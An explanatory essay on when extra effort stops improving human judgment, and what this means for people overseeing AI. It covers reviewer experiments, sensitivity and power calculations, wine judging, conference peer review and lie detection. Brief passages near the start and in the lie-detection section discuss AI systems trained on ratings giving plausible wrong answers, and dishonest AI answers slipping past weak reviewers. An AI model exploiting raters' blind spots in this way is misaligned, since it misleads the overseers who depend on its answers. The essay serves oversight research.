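# When more effort does not improve human judgment, and what that means for overseeing AI

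## What it means for human judgment to stop improving with effort

People can often judge better with more effort, such as by taking longer, getting training, looking things up or asking a colleague. But on some tasks, accuracy soon reaches a level where any amount of extra time or money barely improves it. That level may be close to chance or quite high, and it can differ between tasks that look alike.

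This matters to anyone who relies on people to check the work of AI systems. Suppose a team uses an AI to copy figures out of company reports, and reviewers check them before anyone acts on them. Mistakes are still getting through. The team has money for more reviewer time, but it needs to know whether that would improve the checking.

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, gave nearly this job to 2,784 people recruited online. Each reviewer saw tables of greenhouse gas emissions, each beside a value labelled as the AI's reading. The researchers had written the values themselves and planted several kinds of error. Reviewers caught 82% of digit errors and about 77% of values that belonged to another year or emissions category. They caught 31% of the errors that could be spotted only by understanding the rules for what counts as a valid figure, although those rules appeared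 at the bottom of every screen. More time might well raise the 82%, but it is much less clear that it would raise the 31%, since a reviewer who has misunderstood a rule can study the table for longer and still reach the same verdict.

### Why AI developers depend on human judges

Human judgments shape AI systems during training as well as afterwards. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard training method, people compare a system's outputs, and developers train the system to produce outputs that people would rate highly. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, point out that the method depends on the rater's ability to tell whether an output is correct or valuable. Where raters cannot tell, training rewards whatever looks right to them. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, gave reasons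 to expect such failures: raters have biases, they lack specialist knowledge, and some questions take more thinking than a person can do in the time available. They added that an AI can give plausible wrong answers without intent to deceive, because a system trained on human ratings may have no notion of truth apart from what people rate best.

Researchers proposed scalable oversight for this situation, meaning methods intended to let people supervise AI systems on work they could not judge unaided. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues distinguish two uses of these methods, which are training a system so that honesty becomes its best policy and catching false answers from a finished system. The need is greatest on tasks that lack clear criteria of success and on which human judgment is systematically wrong. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues call these hard-to-supervise tasks in *Automated Alignment Is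 Harder Than You Think* (2026), and one of their examples is deciding how much a given experiment bears on whether an AI is safe to deploy. They think that choosing judges carefully, training them and giving them better interfaces will probably not be enough on such tasks, because human judgment is fundamentally limited. This prediction may hold for only some of these tasks.

Three arrangements come up often in this literature. In debate, two AIs argue for opposing answers and a judge decides between them. In consultancy, a single AI argues for one answer, right or wrong, and the judge decides whether to accept it; in a variant, open consultancy, the AI argues for the answer it prefers. In task decomposition, people judge the parts of a task that is too hard to judge whole, and the method combines their judgments into a verdict on the whole task. All three need a person, or a stand-in for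 one, to judge well at some point, which is why Irving and Askell called for experiments on human judges.

### The kinds of effort

"Effort" here means anything spent to judge better. It comes in forms that a budget can easily blur together:

- **time per case**, the minutes a reviewer spends on one item;
- **training**, meaning instruction and supervised practice before the real work;
- **experience**, the cases a reviewer has already judged on the job;
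- **pay**, including bonuses for accuracy;
- **research**, looking for evidence beyond the material under review;
- **more judges** on the same case.

A judge can stop gaining from one of these and still gain from another. Pay is the clearest example, because it can only increase willingness. Beck and colleagues promised half of their reviewers a £0.75 bonus for finishing among the most accurate tenth, but accuracy did not improve. They suggested that the reviewers may already have been doing their best on a task that was hard for them, or that the bonus may have been too small and too unlikely to matter.

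In *Cognitive Biases*, Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023) had addressed the objection that the incentives were too small, though in a different setting. They gave 1,236 students in Nairobi reasoning problems that people often get wrong, such as working out the chance that a woman has cancer after a positive mammogram. Some students could earn up to $1.30 and others $130, which was more than a month's typical income in the group. The larger sum made students spend about 40% longer on the problems. On five of the six tasks it made no statistically detectable difference to how often they were right, and error rates under the highest stakes still ranged from 40% to 90%. Accuracy did improve on the sixth task, a set of short puzzles with a tempting wrong answer that people can often avoid by slowing down.

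The experiment rules out gains larger than 3 to 18 percentage points, depending on the task, but it does not rule out small benefits. Reasoning puzzles are also very different from reviewing an AI's output. A manager should be more worried that informed people badly misjudged the result in advance. Enke and colleagues asked 68 researchers, a mix of professional experimental economists and Harvard students with graduate-level exposure to the subject, to forecast it. On average, the forecasters expected performance to rise by 25% when students went from no payment to the standard one, and by another 25% when the payment became very large.

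Training can improve people's judgment even when a bonus does not. *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026) reports on a project in which people label and describe video clips using a detailed technical vocabulary. New annotators typically need one and a half to three months of paid training before they score 90% or more on exams with unseen material, and this training is the project's largest expense. The figure comes from running the project, so it does not separate the effect of learning from the effect of weaker annotators dropping out. Still, a manager who had tested only bonuses or an extra minute per clip could have concluded that these annotators had reached their limit when they were months away from it.

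### The effort curve

An effort curve plots accuracy on a task against the amount of one kind of effort. A plateau is the part of the curve where more of that effort adds little or no accuracy.

Psychologists have plotted the accuracy of judgments against the time taken to make them since at least 1911, when Henmon asked people which of two lines was longer and sorted their answers by speed. *The speed-accuracy tradeoff* (Heitz, 2014) reviews this work and describes the curve that researchers commonly fit to the data, in which accuracy approaches a limit exponentially. Three numbers define the curve: the time at which judgments first become more accurate than guessing, the rate at which accuracy then rises, and the limit.

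Here is an invented example. Reviewers decide whether an AI's answer is right or wrong, and half of the answers are wrong. With no time to look, the reviewers guess and score 50%. Their ceiling is 60%. The gap to the ceiling shrinks exponentially with a time constant of 5 minutes, so that accuracy after *t* minutes, in per cent, is

60 − 10 × e^(−t/5)

| Minutes per case | Accuracy | Gain over the row above |
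|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | – |
| 5 | 56.3% | 6.3 points |
| 10 | 58.6% | 2.3 points |
| 20 | 59.8% | 1.2 points |

Each time constant closes about 63% of the remaining gap. Over 1,000 cases, the first five minutes per case take about 83 hours and yield 63 more correct verdicts than guessing would. Going from 5 minutes to 20 takes another 250 hours and yields 35 more correct verdicts.

The rate at which judgment improves and the ceiling it reaches are separate properties that are easily confused. Heitz recounts an experiment in which people had to name a letter surrounded by distracting letters, under deadlines of 200 to 700 milliseconds. People with high working memory gained accuracy faster than those with low working memory, but both groups seemed to reach the same level given enough time. Testing them only at one short deadline would have made the faster group look like better judges.

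Those deadlines are fractions of a second, and a reviewer working for twenty minutes on a legal question may not follow the same formula. The reviewer's accuracy might rise in steps, for example on finding the document that settles the question, or fall with fatigue. It might also be flat at first. *Decoupling speed and accuracy in an urgent decision-making task* summarises the psychologist Wickelgren's description of a typical curve, which starts with a delay during which people perform at chance, then climbs steeply, then levels off. If a team tried one minute per case and then two, and saw no difference, its reviewers could still be in that delay.

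It also matters whether the horizontal axis shows the time people are given or the time they take. *An Overview of Models for Response Times and Processes in Cognitive Tests* treats these as different questions. It makes sense that accuracy rises when people are given more time, but those who take longer over an item may be either careful or stuck. The reviewers in Beck and colleagues' experiment chose their own pace, and the raw correlation between time spent and accuracy was close to zero. When the researchers grouped people by total time and adjusted for age, sex, ethnicity and attitudes to AI, slower reviewers were somewhat more accurate. Neither result shows what would happen if the team gave everybody ten more minutes.

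### What to measure besides accuracy

Accuracy alone can mislead, because it can change when a judge simply accepts or rejects more often, without noticing anything new. Beck and colleagues scored each reviewer on seven suggestions, four of which were wrong. A reviewer who rejected all seven without reading them would have been right 57% of the time, and one who accepted all seven would have been right 43% of the time.

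To get round this, researchers split accuracy into two rates. The *hit rate* is the share of flawed answers that a reviewer flags, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of sound answers that she flags. Suppose, in another invented example, that a reviewer checks 200 AI answers, of which 100 contain an error. She flags 69 of the flawed answers and 31 of the sound ones. After a training session about how often AI systems go wrong, she checks a similar batch and flags 84 of the flawed answers and 50 of the sound ones.

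| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 69% | 84% |
| False-alarm rate | 31% | 50% |
| Accuracy | 69% | 67% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.0 | 1.0 |

A manager who counted only the errors caught would call the training a success. *Sensitivity*, written d′ and pronounced "d prime", gives a different picture. It measures how well a judge separates two kinds of case, apart from any leaning toward one answer:

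d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z turns a percentage into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 31% becomes about −0.5. So d′ is 0.5 − (−0.5) = 1.0 before the training and 1.0 − 0 = 1.0 after it. A judge who cannot tell the two kinds of case apart has a d′ of 0, however many she flags.

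The training changed her *response bias*, her tendency to favor one answer regardless of the case. A common measure of this bias is minus half the sum of the two z values, and a negative value indicates a readiness to flag. Here it moved from 0 to −0.5. That shift may be worthwhile if missed errors do far more harm than false alarms, but the team could have achieved it without the training by asking her to flag more. An effort curve is therefore often more informative with d′ on the vertical axis. Experimenters fit the exponential curve to d′ directly, as in *Hierarchical structure and memory mechanisms in agreement attraction*, a study of how people process sentences.

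*Reliability* is how often a judge gives the same verdict on seeing the same thing again. If our reviewer sees the 200 answers a second time, having forgotten them, and repeats her verdict on 150, she agrees with herself 75% of the time. High reliability doesn't mean she is right, since a reviewer who flags every answer is perfectly consistent.

*Calibration* is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are right. Suppose a reviewer says she is 90% sure of each of 50 verdicts. If she is well calibrated, about 45 will be correct. If only 33 are correct, she is overconfident, and anyone who weighs her verdicts by her confidence will trust them too much.

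### Three ways for extra effort to disappoint

In the invented curve above, judgment levels off near chance, with four verdicts in ten still wrong. The team cannot safely act on any single verdict, even if reviewers are given more time.

A plateau well above chance is a different case, even though further effort is still wasted. If reviewers level off at 90%, their verdicts are valuable and the team should keep using them, but it should cut the review time that adds nothing and look at whether training or a second reviewer would do more. The bonus result from Beck and colleagues falls between the two cases. Reviewers handled about two-thirds of the suggestions correctly with or without the bonus, which is better than rejecting every suggestion but far from safe.

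An average like that can also hide cases on which people do worse than a coin toss. Reviewers accepted most of the errors that depended on the rules. They also did badly on a table whose value was correct but looked wrong to anyone who did not know two ways of accounting for emissions from purchased electricity, and only 21% judged it properly. A misunderstanding of the rules can explain both results, while a general tendency to accept the AI's work can explain only the first. Spending more time applying a misunderstood rule may simply make reviewers surer of it.

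Rising confidence without rising accuracy is the most dangerous of these patterns because it looks like progress from outside. In a classic 1965 study, *Overconfidence in case-study judgments*, Oskamp had people read a case study of one person in stages and answer questions about that person as they went. According to the textbook *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*, the readers' confidence rose with each stage but their accuracy did not increase significantly, and by the end more than 90% of them were overconfident. In *Effects of amount of information on judgment accuracy and confidence* (2008), Tsai, Klayman and Hastie concluded from later experiments that people making judgments do not allow for the limits on their ability to use extra information.

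Extra effort does not always raise confidence more than accuracy. The Nairobi students who worked 40% longer for the large bonus reported almost the same confidence as everyone else, as if they sensed that the extra work had not helped. Sometimes effort improves judgment overall but also creates false confidence. In *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), people spent about 20 minutes researching whether an AI's answer to a specialist question was right. On average, the research raised the odds they gave to the correct answer, but it also made them more confident in the AI's answer when the AI was wrong.

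## Measuring whether effort helps, with and without an answer key

The team whose reviewers check figures from company reports can test whether more reviewer time would catch more errors. This is easiest when somebody already knows the right answers. Without those answers, the team can still learn something, but less.

### Choosing the cases and assigning the effort

The team first needs an *answer key*, a set of cases with known correct answers. It can reuse old cases that experts have since settled by slow checking, or plant errors in sound work, as Beck and colleagues did. Planting errors takes little work, but people plant the errors they can imagine, and those may be easier to spot than an AI's real ones. The key also has to come from a more reliable source than the judgments being tested. If ordinary reviewers wrote it, answers that repeated their mistakes would be scored as correct.

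Next, the team should randomly assign how much effort each case gets. A computer might assign five minutes to one case and fifteen to the next. Many teams already have logs of how long reviewers spent on each case, but using these instead would be misleading because people spend longer on hard cases.

Suppose a reviewer spends 3 minutes on each easy case and gets 90% right, and 12 minutes on each hard case and gets 60% right. In the log, her slow verdicts are 30 points less accurate than her quick ones, so a reader could conclude that the extra time did harm. But if she had stopped after 3 minutes on the hard cases, she would have gotten only 50% right, so the extra 9 minutes improved her accuracy by 10 points. Adjusting for difficulty helps only to the extent that the team can measure difficulty. Studies of how long radiologists look at an image have the same weakness.

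Training and experience raise a similar problem. Callaham and Tercier (2007), in *The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers*, asked 306 experienced reviewers for a specialty medical journal about their backgrounds and compared their answers with editors' ratings of 2,856 reviews. Such a comparison might help an editor choose reviewers, but it can't show whether a course is worth paying for, because reviewers who take courses may already differ from those who don't.

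NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, designed an experiment on AI-assisted reviewing for 2026 that is a good model for random assignment. For each paper, a participating reviewer is randomly assigned to work alone, use a language model freely, or use it with structured guidance, so the same person can work under different conditions. Area chairs, who oversee the reviewing of a paper, assess the reviews without knowing which condition produced them. The team could copy this design but randomize the number of minutes spent instead of the AI help.

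A study that assigns review time should test more than two amounts, because two are too few to show whether extra time has stopped helping or has not yet started to help. It should also compare cases by the time assigned, not the time reviewers took. Some reviewers given fifteen minutes will stop after six, probably on the easier cases, and dropping those cases would again mix the effect of time with the difficulty of the case, as happens in the logs.

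### Scoring the verdicts

For each amount of effort, the team calculates the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, and uses them to calculate sensitivity (d′) and response bias. This requires plenty of sound cases as well as flawed ones. In an early evaluation of the Bad News Game, an online game meant to help people spot misinformation, players rated 18 false posts and only 3 true ones. They believed the false posts less after the game, but with so few true posts it was hard to tell whether they had become better at spotting misinformation or just more skeptical of all posts.

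*Mixed News about the Bad News Game* (Graham, Skov and colleagues, 2023) describes four repeats of that experiment by student teams, with 353 participants in all. The teams used 24 false posts and 8 true ones. Belief in the false posts fell again, but belief in the true posts fell almost as much, each by about half a standard deviation. The players had become more suspicious of posts in general and no better at telling true from false.

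In a trial at the *BMJ*, a medical journal, trained reviewers found more major errors in manuscripts than untrained ones did, according to a summary by ASAPbio, a non-profit concerned with scientific publishing. The trained reviewers were also more likely to recommend rejection, so part of the gain may have come from a greater readiness to object. Six months after the training, the gain was no longer apparent. A team that tests a training course should therefore test its reviewers again some months later.

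Reviewers should state their confidence with every verdict, before they learn the answer. The team can then see whether extra effort makes reviewers more accurate, more confident, or both.

The last step is to report separately the cases on which the reviewer's first answer was wrong. Those are the cases that the extra effort is meant to fix. To identify them, the team asks for one verdict after a short look and another at the end. In this invented example, a reviewer judges 200 cases, first after 5 minutes and then after 15:

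| First verdict | Cases | Right after 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 150 | 142 |
| Wrong | 50 | 10 |
| All | 200 | 152 |

The reviewer changed 18 verdicts, correcting 10 mistakes and making 8 new ones, so her accuracy rose only from 75% to 76%. It would have risen by the same amount if she had corrected 2 mistakes and changed nothing else. Both cases look like a plateau, but the remedy might be different. The 40 original mistakes she didn't correct deserve a close look, especially if she became more confident in them.

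Two precautions make this comparison fairer. Some first mistakes are slips that people would fix if asked again, so a comparison group should give its second verdict straight after the first. People may also defend an early verdict because they have committed to it, which the team can check for by asking some reviewers for only a final verdict.

### How many judgments the experiment needs

Suppose reviewers now get 54% of difficult cases right, and the team wants to know whether more time would raise that to 59%. It accepts a 5% risk of announcing a difference where none exists. It also wants 80% *power*, which is the chance of detecting a rise of this size if it is real. The standard formula for the number of independent judgments in each group is

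n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.54 × 0.46 + 0.59 × 0.41) / 0.05² ≈ 1,540

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 are the bell-curve values for the 5% level and the 80% power. The middle bracket reflects how much single verdicts vary by chance. The gap of 0.05 is squared, so detecting a rise half as large would take about four times as many judgments.

Few teams would think of collecting 1,540 judgments with the extra time and another 1,540 without it. Smaller experiments usually miss the improvement:

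| Judgments per group | Chance of detecting a rise from 54% to 59% |
|---|---|
| 100 | 11% |
| 400 | 30% |
| 800 | 52% |
| 1,540 | 80% |

With 100 judgments per group, then, about nine in ten experiments would show no statistically significant improvement even though there was one. Yet for a reviewer with no response bias, going from 54% to 59% more than doubles her ability to separate good answers from bad ones, with d′ rising from 0.20 to 0.46.

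Research on training peer reviewers may have run into this problem. In *Does mentoring new peer reviewers improve review quality*, Houry, Green and Callaham (2012) paired 24 new reviewers at an emergency-medicine journal with experienced mentors. They reported no improvement compared with 22 reviewers without mentors, but a trial that small could easily miss a modest benefit. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* pooled four trials with 616 reviewers and also found no effect of training on review quality, though the range of plausible effects was still fairly wide and results differed considerably between trials. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, concluded from a broader set of studies that training may slightly improve reviewers' ability to detect errors. The two conclusions are compatible, since training could help reviewers find a few more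 errors without changing how editors rate their reviews.

Before running the experiment, a team can decide on the smallest gain in accuracy worth paying for. Suppose ten more minutes per case would be worth the money only if accuracy rose by at least 5 points. If the 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from −2 to +3 points, the team can stop paying for the extra time. An interval from −9 to +19 points, which is about what 100 judgments per group would give, is too wide to show whether the extra time is worth the money.

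The formula also assumes that the judgments are independent, and several judgments by one person are not. A reviewer who misunderstands a rule will get many cases wrong for the same reason. To allow for this, divide the number of judgments by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where *m* is the number of judgments per person and ρ, the intraclass correlation, is the share of the variation in correctness that comes from differences between people. Suppose 77 reviewers in each group judge 20 cases each, which makes 1,540 judgments, and ρ is 0.05. The divisor is 1.95, so the 1,540 judgments carry about as much information as 790 independent ones, and the power drops from 80% to 52%. Getting it back would take about 150 reviewers per group. If a single reviewer made all 1,540 judgments, they would be worth only about 20 independent ones for drawing conclusions about reviewers in general.

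The team can avoid much of this burden by giving every reviewer more time on some cases and less on others, because differences between people then largely cancel out. It should also use many different cases. If everyone judges the same 20, the result may depend on something peculiar to them.

### Wine tasting: judging the same thing twice

Many tasks have no answer key. For example, there is no accepted test of whether a wine deserved its gold medal. But researchers can serve the same wine more than once, without telling the judge, and see whether the verdict changes.

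Hodgson (2008), in *An Examination of Judge Reliability at a major U.S. Wine Competition*, analysed tests of judges' consistency at the California State Fair from 2005 to 2008. Between 65 and 70 judges took part each year. Each panel of four expert judges received a flight of 30 wines that included three samples poured from the same bottle. About 10% of judges kept their scores for identical wines within a single medal group, and another 10% sometimes gave the same wine scores ranging from bronze to gold. Judges were more consistent about wines they disliked. Hodgson also estimated that only about half of the panels gave awards based solely on the quality of the wine.

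Staying within a medal group is a demanding standard because even a very consistent judge can cross a boundary. Under the rules of the International Organisation of Vine and Wine, a bronze medal starts at 80 points and a silver at 85, so a judge who scored the same wine 84, 85 and 86 would have given it both bronze and silver. But such small differences cannot explain a swing from bronze to gold.

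If a few judges were reliably good, the fair could identify them and let the others go. Hodgson's results suggest that this would not work, because the most consistent judges one year did not stand out the next. Some of them had probably been lucky. A judge who chose at random among no award, bronze, silver and gold, with equal probability, would give all three glasses in a set the same result one time in sixteen. *Criteria for Accrediting Expert Wine Judges* proposes a test that allows for such luck. Few judges at a major competition passed it, and many who failed had vast professional experience. This is a reason not to treat experience as a sign of reliability, although it doesn't show whether those judges would have been worse without theirs.

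Wine may be unusually hard to judge consistently. In 2012 Ashton compared experienced wine judges with people in six other professions and found that the wine judges were less reliable and agreed less with one another. This comparison is only a rough guide, because professions differ in what they judge and how researchers score it.

Gawel and Godden (2008), in *Evaluation of the consistency of wine quality assessments from expert wine tasters*, reported more favourable results from a larger group. Over 15 years they tested 571 tasters, three-quarters of them winemakers, who were attending an advanced course in Australia. The tasters knew they were being assessed but not which wines were duplicates. Two-thirds of them showed a statistically significant correlation between their first and second scores for red wines, and half did for whites. Most tasters gave duplicate wines similar scores,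 and this was not because they scored every wine much the same. Gawel and Godden suggested that the colour of red wines may have helped, as a visible cue to quality.

These results conflict with Hodgson's less than they seem to. A significant correlation shows only that a taster did better than chance, which is much easier than staying within one medal group. Half of the tasters did not do even that for white wines, though some may have fallen short only because they tasted too few duplicates.

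### What reliability can and cannot show

Reliability sets an upper limit on accuracy. The reviewer in an earlier example judged 200 AI answers twice and repeated her verdict 75% of the time. Suppose she has the same chance of being right on every case, and that her slips on the two occasions are unrelated. If that chance is about 85%, she will be right twice on 73% of the cases and wrong twice on 2%, which adds up to her 75%. She can't be more accurate than this while disagreeing with herself so often. In general, if *a* is the share of verdicts that a judge repeats, the highest possible accuracy is

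½ × (1 + √(2a − 1))

When a judge gives scores instead of yes-or-no verdicts, the corresponding limit is the square root of the correlation between her first and second scores. If that correlation is 0.5, her scores cannot correlate with the truth at more than about 0.71.

There is no corresponding lower limit, because a reviewer who was right 15% of the time would repeat her own answers as often as one who was right 85% of the time.

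Low reliability does not prove that effort is useless, either. Hodgson did not vary how long judges spent on a wine or how many wines they tasted in a sitting. *Stochastic error and biases remain in blind wine ratings* (Bodington, 2023) collects evidence that ratings depend on more than the wine. Tasters gave New Jersey wines higher marks when they thought the wines came from California. Tasting order also affects ratings, and one experiment found knowledgeable tasters more prone to order effects than novices. Background music can change even professionals' ratings, and temperature changes how a wine feels in the mouth. An organiser can control some of these conditions, for instance by varying the order between judges or serving fewer wines at a time, which might make verdicts more consistent.

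Evidence about training is thinner. Lake Tahoe News' *South Lake Tahoe restaurateur judges State Fair wine competition* reported that by 2013, prospective judges at the California fair had to pass a sensory exam run by the University of California, Davis, which also offered a tasting course. We can't tell from this whether the course works, because there is no comparable group of judges without it. Gawel and Godden saw no systematic change in tasters' performance over the 15 years they studied. For red wines, however, the combined scores of three tasters were more consistent than individual scores, though the trend was less clear for whites. Averaging scores across judges can therefore help even when each judge is inconsistent.

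To learn whether some kind of effort helps on a task like this, an organiser could assign it at random and check whether reliability rises. Higher reliability raises the limit on accuracy, but may not raise accuracy itself. Part of the task may have an answer key. For example, wine judges have to recognise faults, so an organiser could add a known fault to some glasses and measure how well the judges detect it, using d′.

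### Conference peer review: two committees for one paper

Peer review also has no answer key, because nobody has a list of the papers that deserved acceptance. In 2014 and 2021, the chairs of NeurIPS sent about a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees and compared the decisions. This measures agreement between groups of people, whereas Hodgson measured how closely each judge agreed with himself or herself.

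Cortes and Lawrence (2021) looked back at the first experiment, which they had run, in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) reported the second in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*.

| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in the comparison | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which the committees disagreed | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |
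| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | about half | about half |

The disagreement expected by chance depends on what share of papers each committee accepts. In 2021 each accepted about 22.7%, so two committees deciding by lottery would have disagreed on 2 × 0.227 × 0.773, or 35.1%, of the papers. The real committees disagreed on 23.0%, which is closer to the lottery result than to full agreement. That figure slightly understates disagreement because it counts as agreement the 118 papers that authors withdrew after seeing their reviews. Without them, disagreement was 26.6%.

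Much of the disagreement between the two committees concerned borderline papers. Beygelzimer and colleagues asked the responsible chairs about papers on which the committees had split. In 48% of the answers, the chair said that the paper could have gone either way and that there was no real disagreement. In 45%, the chair stood by their own committee's decision, and in 7%, the chair thought the other committee had been right. But in some cases one committee had found a serious problem that the other had missed, such as an incorrect proof. Those cases have a right answer, and more checking might have found it.

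The 2021 data also give weak evidence about whether extra effort helps. After the first reviews, authors could reply, and reviewers discussed the papers and revised their scores. The correlation between the two committees' average scores was 0.575 before these steps and 0.586 afterwards, so the extra work barely increased agreement between the committees. It may still have corrected errors within each committee. Some authors also replied in detail only to the more favourable set of reviews, which could have reduced agreement.

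Other kinds of effort may increase agreement more. *What works for peer review and decision-making in research funding* describes a randomised trial in which even brief training helped grant reviewers agree with one another, although they scored only summaries of the proposals.

Running a second committee takes a lot of work, and a conference might prefer to estimate disagreement from the reviews it already has. Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, built such an estimate for another machine-learning conference, ICLR, and tested the method against the 2021 experiment. With four reviewers per paper, the method put disagreement at 21.9%, while the experiment had found 26.6%. The estimate may be low partly because reviewers see each other's opinions before they settle their final scores, and the method counts the resulting agreement as evidence about the paper. A team measuring agreement among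 its own reviewers should record their verdicts before they talk.

Cortes and Lawrence warn against pursuing agreement for its own sake. Two committees that chose papers by their number of references would agree perfectly, but their choices would be poor. The same caution applies to AI reviewers. *APRES* (2026), which presents an AI system for revising and evaluating papers, reports that committees of language models can be significantly more consistent than human ones. This could be because they judge better or because they repeat the same mistakes more reliably.

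Cortes and Lawrence used citation counts seven years later as a rough substitute for an answer key. Among accepted papers, reviewers' quality scores did not correlate significantly with later citations (0.05). Among the rejected papers that the researchers could trace, the correlation was weak but real (0.22). They concluded that reviewers were better at recognising weak papers than strong ones. However, citations are a poor measure of quality, and accepted papers have similar scores, which by itself makes a correlation harder to find. Among accepted papers, reviewers' stated confidence predicted citations better than their quality scores did (0.25). Cortes and Lawrence suspect that confidence partly reflects clear writing, which could both reassure reviewers and attract readers.

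## Lie detection and deepfake detection

Psychologists who study lie detection can know which statements are lies because they can ask people to lie. In the usual experiment, some people lie and others tell the truth, perhaps about their opinions or a staged theft, and strangers judge which is which. Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, pooled the results of 206 documents reporting such experiments, with 24,483 judges in all. On average, the judges were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

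A typical experiment had about 40 judges, who each heard 16 statements lasting just under a minute. The judges, mostly students, had no lie detector, no training and no way to check facts. Accuracy varied little between groups. Of the 292 groups that gave yes-or-no verdicts, fewer than one in seven averaged above 60%, and the best group reached 73%. The extreme results came mostly from small experiments, which suggests that many of them were due to chance.

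### What the 54% hides

Judges recognised 61% of the truths but only 47% of the lies. If we count a lie as the thing to be flagged, their hit rate was 47% and their false-alarm rate was 39%, because they called 39% of the truths lies. Sensitivity is then

d′ = z(0.47) − z(0.39) = −0.08 − (−0.28) = 0.20

The reviewer in the earlier example had a d′ of 1.0. Response bias here is +0.18, which indicates a reluctance to call anything a lie. When Bond and DePaulo calculated d′ separately for each of 207 groups, the mean was 0.24. This is slightly higher than the d′ calculated from averaged hit rates, because averaging across trusting and suspicious groups first slightly understates their ability.

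This leaning toward "true" barely lowers accuracy when half of the statements are lies, as in most of these experiments. A judge with a d′ of 0.20 and no leaning would also score 54%. The leaning affects accuracy more when lies are very common or very rare. Bond and DePaulo estimated that people would be right about 60% of the time if nobody lied and about 48% of the time if everybody did.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 statements are lies. Judges with these average rates would flag 47 of the lies and 351 of the 900 truths. Only 12% of the flagged statements would be lies, compared with 10% of all the statements. If reviewers were no better than this at spotting an AI's dishonest answers, checking the answers they flagged would be hardly better than checking answers at random.

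Another measure in this literature makes judges look better at detecting lies. On average, their ratings of truths and lies differed by about 0.40 standard deviations, which is larger than most effects in social psychology. Unlike d′, this measure divides the gap by the spread between judges, so a small gap looks large when judges are similar.

### Experience and talent

In 2008, the same two psychologists studied how much judges differ. Chance alone would produce some high scorers. If everyone's true accuracy were 54%, about 7% of judges would still get at least 12 of 16 statements right. Using data from 247 groups, the psychologists removed the spread that luck would produce and found that people's ability to detect lies had a standard deviation of less than one percentage point. People differed more in how readily they believed others. So an employer who hired the top scorers on a lie-detection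 test would mostly be hiring lucky people. Hodgson's results suggested the same about wine judges.

Job experience does not seem to help much either. In 19 studies, people whose work exposes them to lies, such as police officers, judges, psychiatrists and auditors, assessed the same statements as lay people. The professionals did no better, and Bond and DePaulo's estimate was precise enough to rule out all but a very small advantage. Aamodt and Custer, who also pooled earlier studies in 2006, found that professionals were correct 55.5% of the time and lay people 54.2%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

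Professionals may be more suspicious, though. Across the literature, they called 52% of statements true, while other judges called 56% true. Meissner and Kassin found the same tendency in 2002 in a handful of studies of investigators. Experience and training had not made the investigators better at telling lies from truths, but had made them more likely to see lies. As with the wine judges, these comparisons cannot show how experience affected anyone, but they show that an employer can't treat years of service as evidence of skill.

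Accuracy depended more on whether judges had encountered the speaker before, and whether they could hear or read the speaker's words, than on who the judges were. Judges who had already seen or heard the speaker were right 56% of the time, compared with 52% for those who had not. People scored 50.5% from silent video, 53% from sound alone and 54% from both together. In experiments that compared these conditions directly, people who read a transcript did better than people who watched silent video, and about as well as people who could see and hear the speaker. A reviewer who has only an AI's written answer therefore probably loses little by having no face to watch.

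### Does training teach people to discriminate or to suspect?

Training has a better record than experience. Across 30 experiments involving 3,614 people, trained judges were more accurate than untrained ones by an average of 0.33 standard deviations. A higher estimate of 0.50 is also in circulation, but it comes from 16 published experiments, counts some of their control groups more than once, and excludes 13 other experiments whose average effect was 0.08.

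A training gain of 0.33 standard deviations might raise accuracy from 54% to 58%. People in these experiments judged about 20 statements each, so chance alone would give their scores a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points, and a third of that is roughly 4 points. The gain would about double their d′, but trained judges would still misjudge about four statements in ten.

A course that only made people more suspicious would also catch more lies. The difference shows in how they treat the truths. In this invented example, both courses raise the share of lies caught from 47% to 54%:

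| | Lies recognised | Truths recognised | Accuracy | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47% | 61% | 54% | 0.20 |
| After a course that teaches only suspicion | 54% | 54% | 54% | 0.20 |
| After a course that teaches discrimination | 54% | 61% | 57.5% | 0.38 |

Only 11 of the 30 experiments reported accuracy on lies and truths separately. In those, training improved accuracy on lies by 0.42 standard deviations and barely changed accuracy on truths (0.06). Pure suspicion would have made people worse at recognising truths, so the average course seems to have taught some real ability to tell lies from truths. This result looks more like the last row of the table than the one above it.

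Results varied around this average, however. In three of the 11 experiments, training made people significantly worse at recognizing truths, and in six it made them significantly better. Much depended on what the course taught people to look for. Courses on the signs of lying improved accuracy only on lies, while courses on the signs of truthfulness improved accuracy on both, by 0.78 standard deviations for truths and 0.25 for lies.

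Part of the gain from training is probably just a change in how readily people judge that someone is lying. In 2009 Masip and colleagues taught people useless cues, telling some that these were signs of lying and others that they were signs of honesty. People's verdicts moved strongly in the direction they had been taught. But useless training doesn't seem to raise overall accuracy. In five experiments that gave people made-up cues or false feedback, the average gain was small enough to be due to chance. This is some reassurance that the gain from real courses doesn't come only from greater suspicion, and it suggests that a team testing a course should give its comparison group a plausible fake one.

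Among the real courses, those that taught people to attend to what was said had about twice the effect of those that taught them to watch gestures or listen to tone of voice (0.65 against 0.28). Accounts of real events tend to contain more detail, more spontaneous corrections and more admissions of having forgotten something, all of which people can learn to look for. Visible signs of lying are much weaker. Hartwig and Bond examined whether the judges or the cues are at fault, as discussed under "Working out why extra effort has stopped helping". Simply telling people after each verdict whether they had been right had little effect (0.19).

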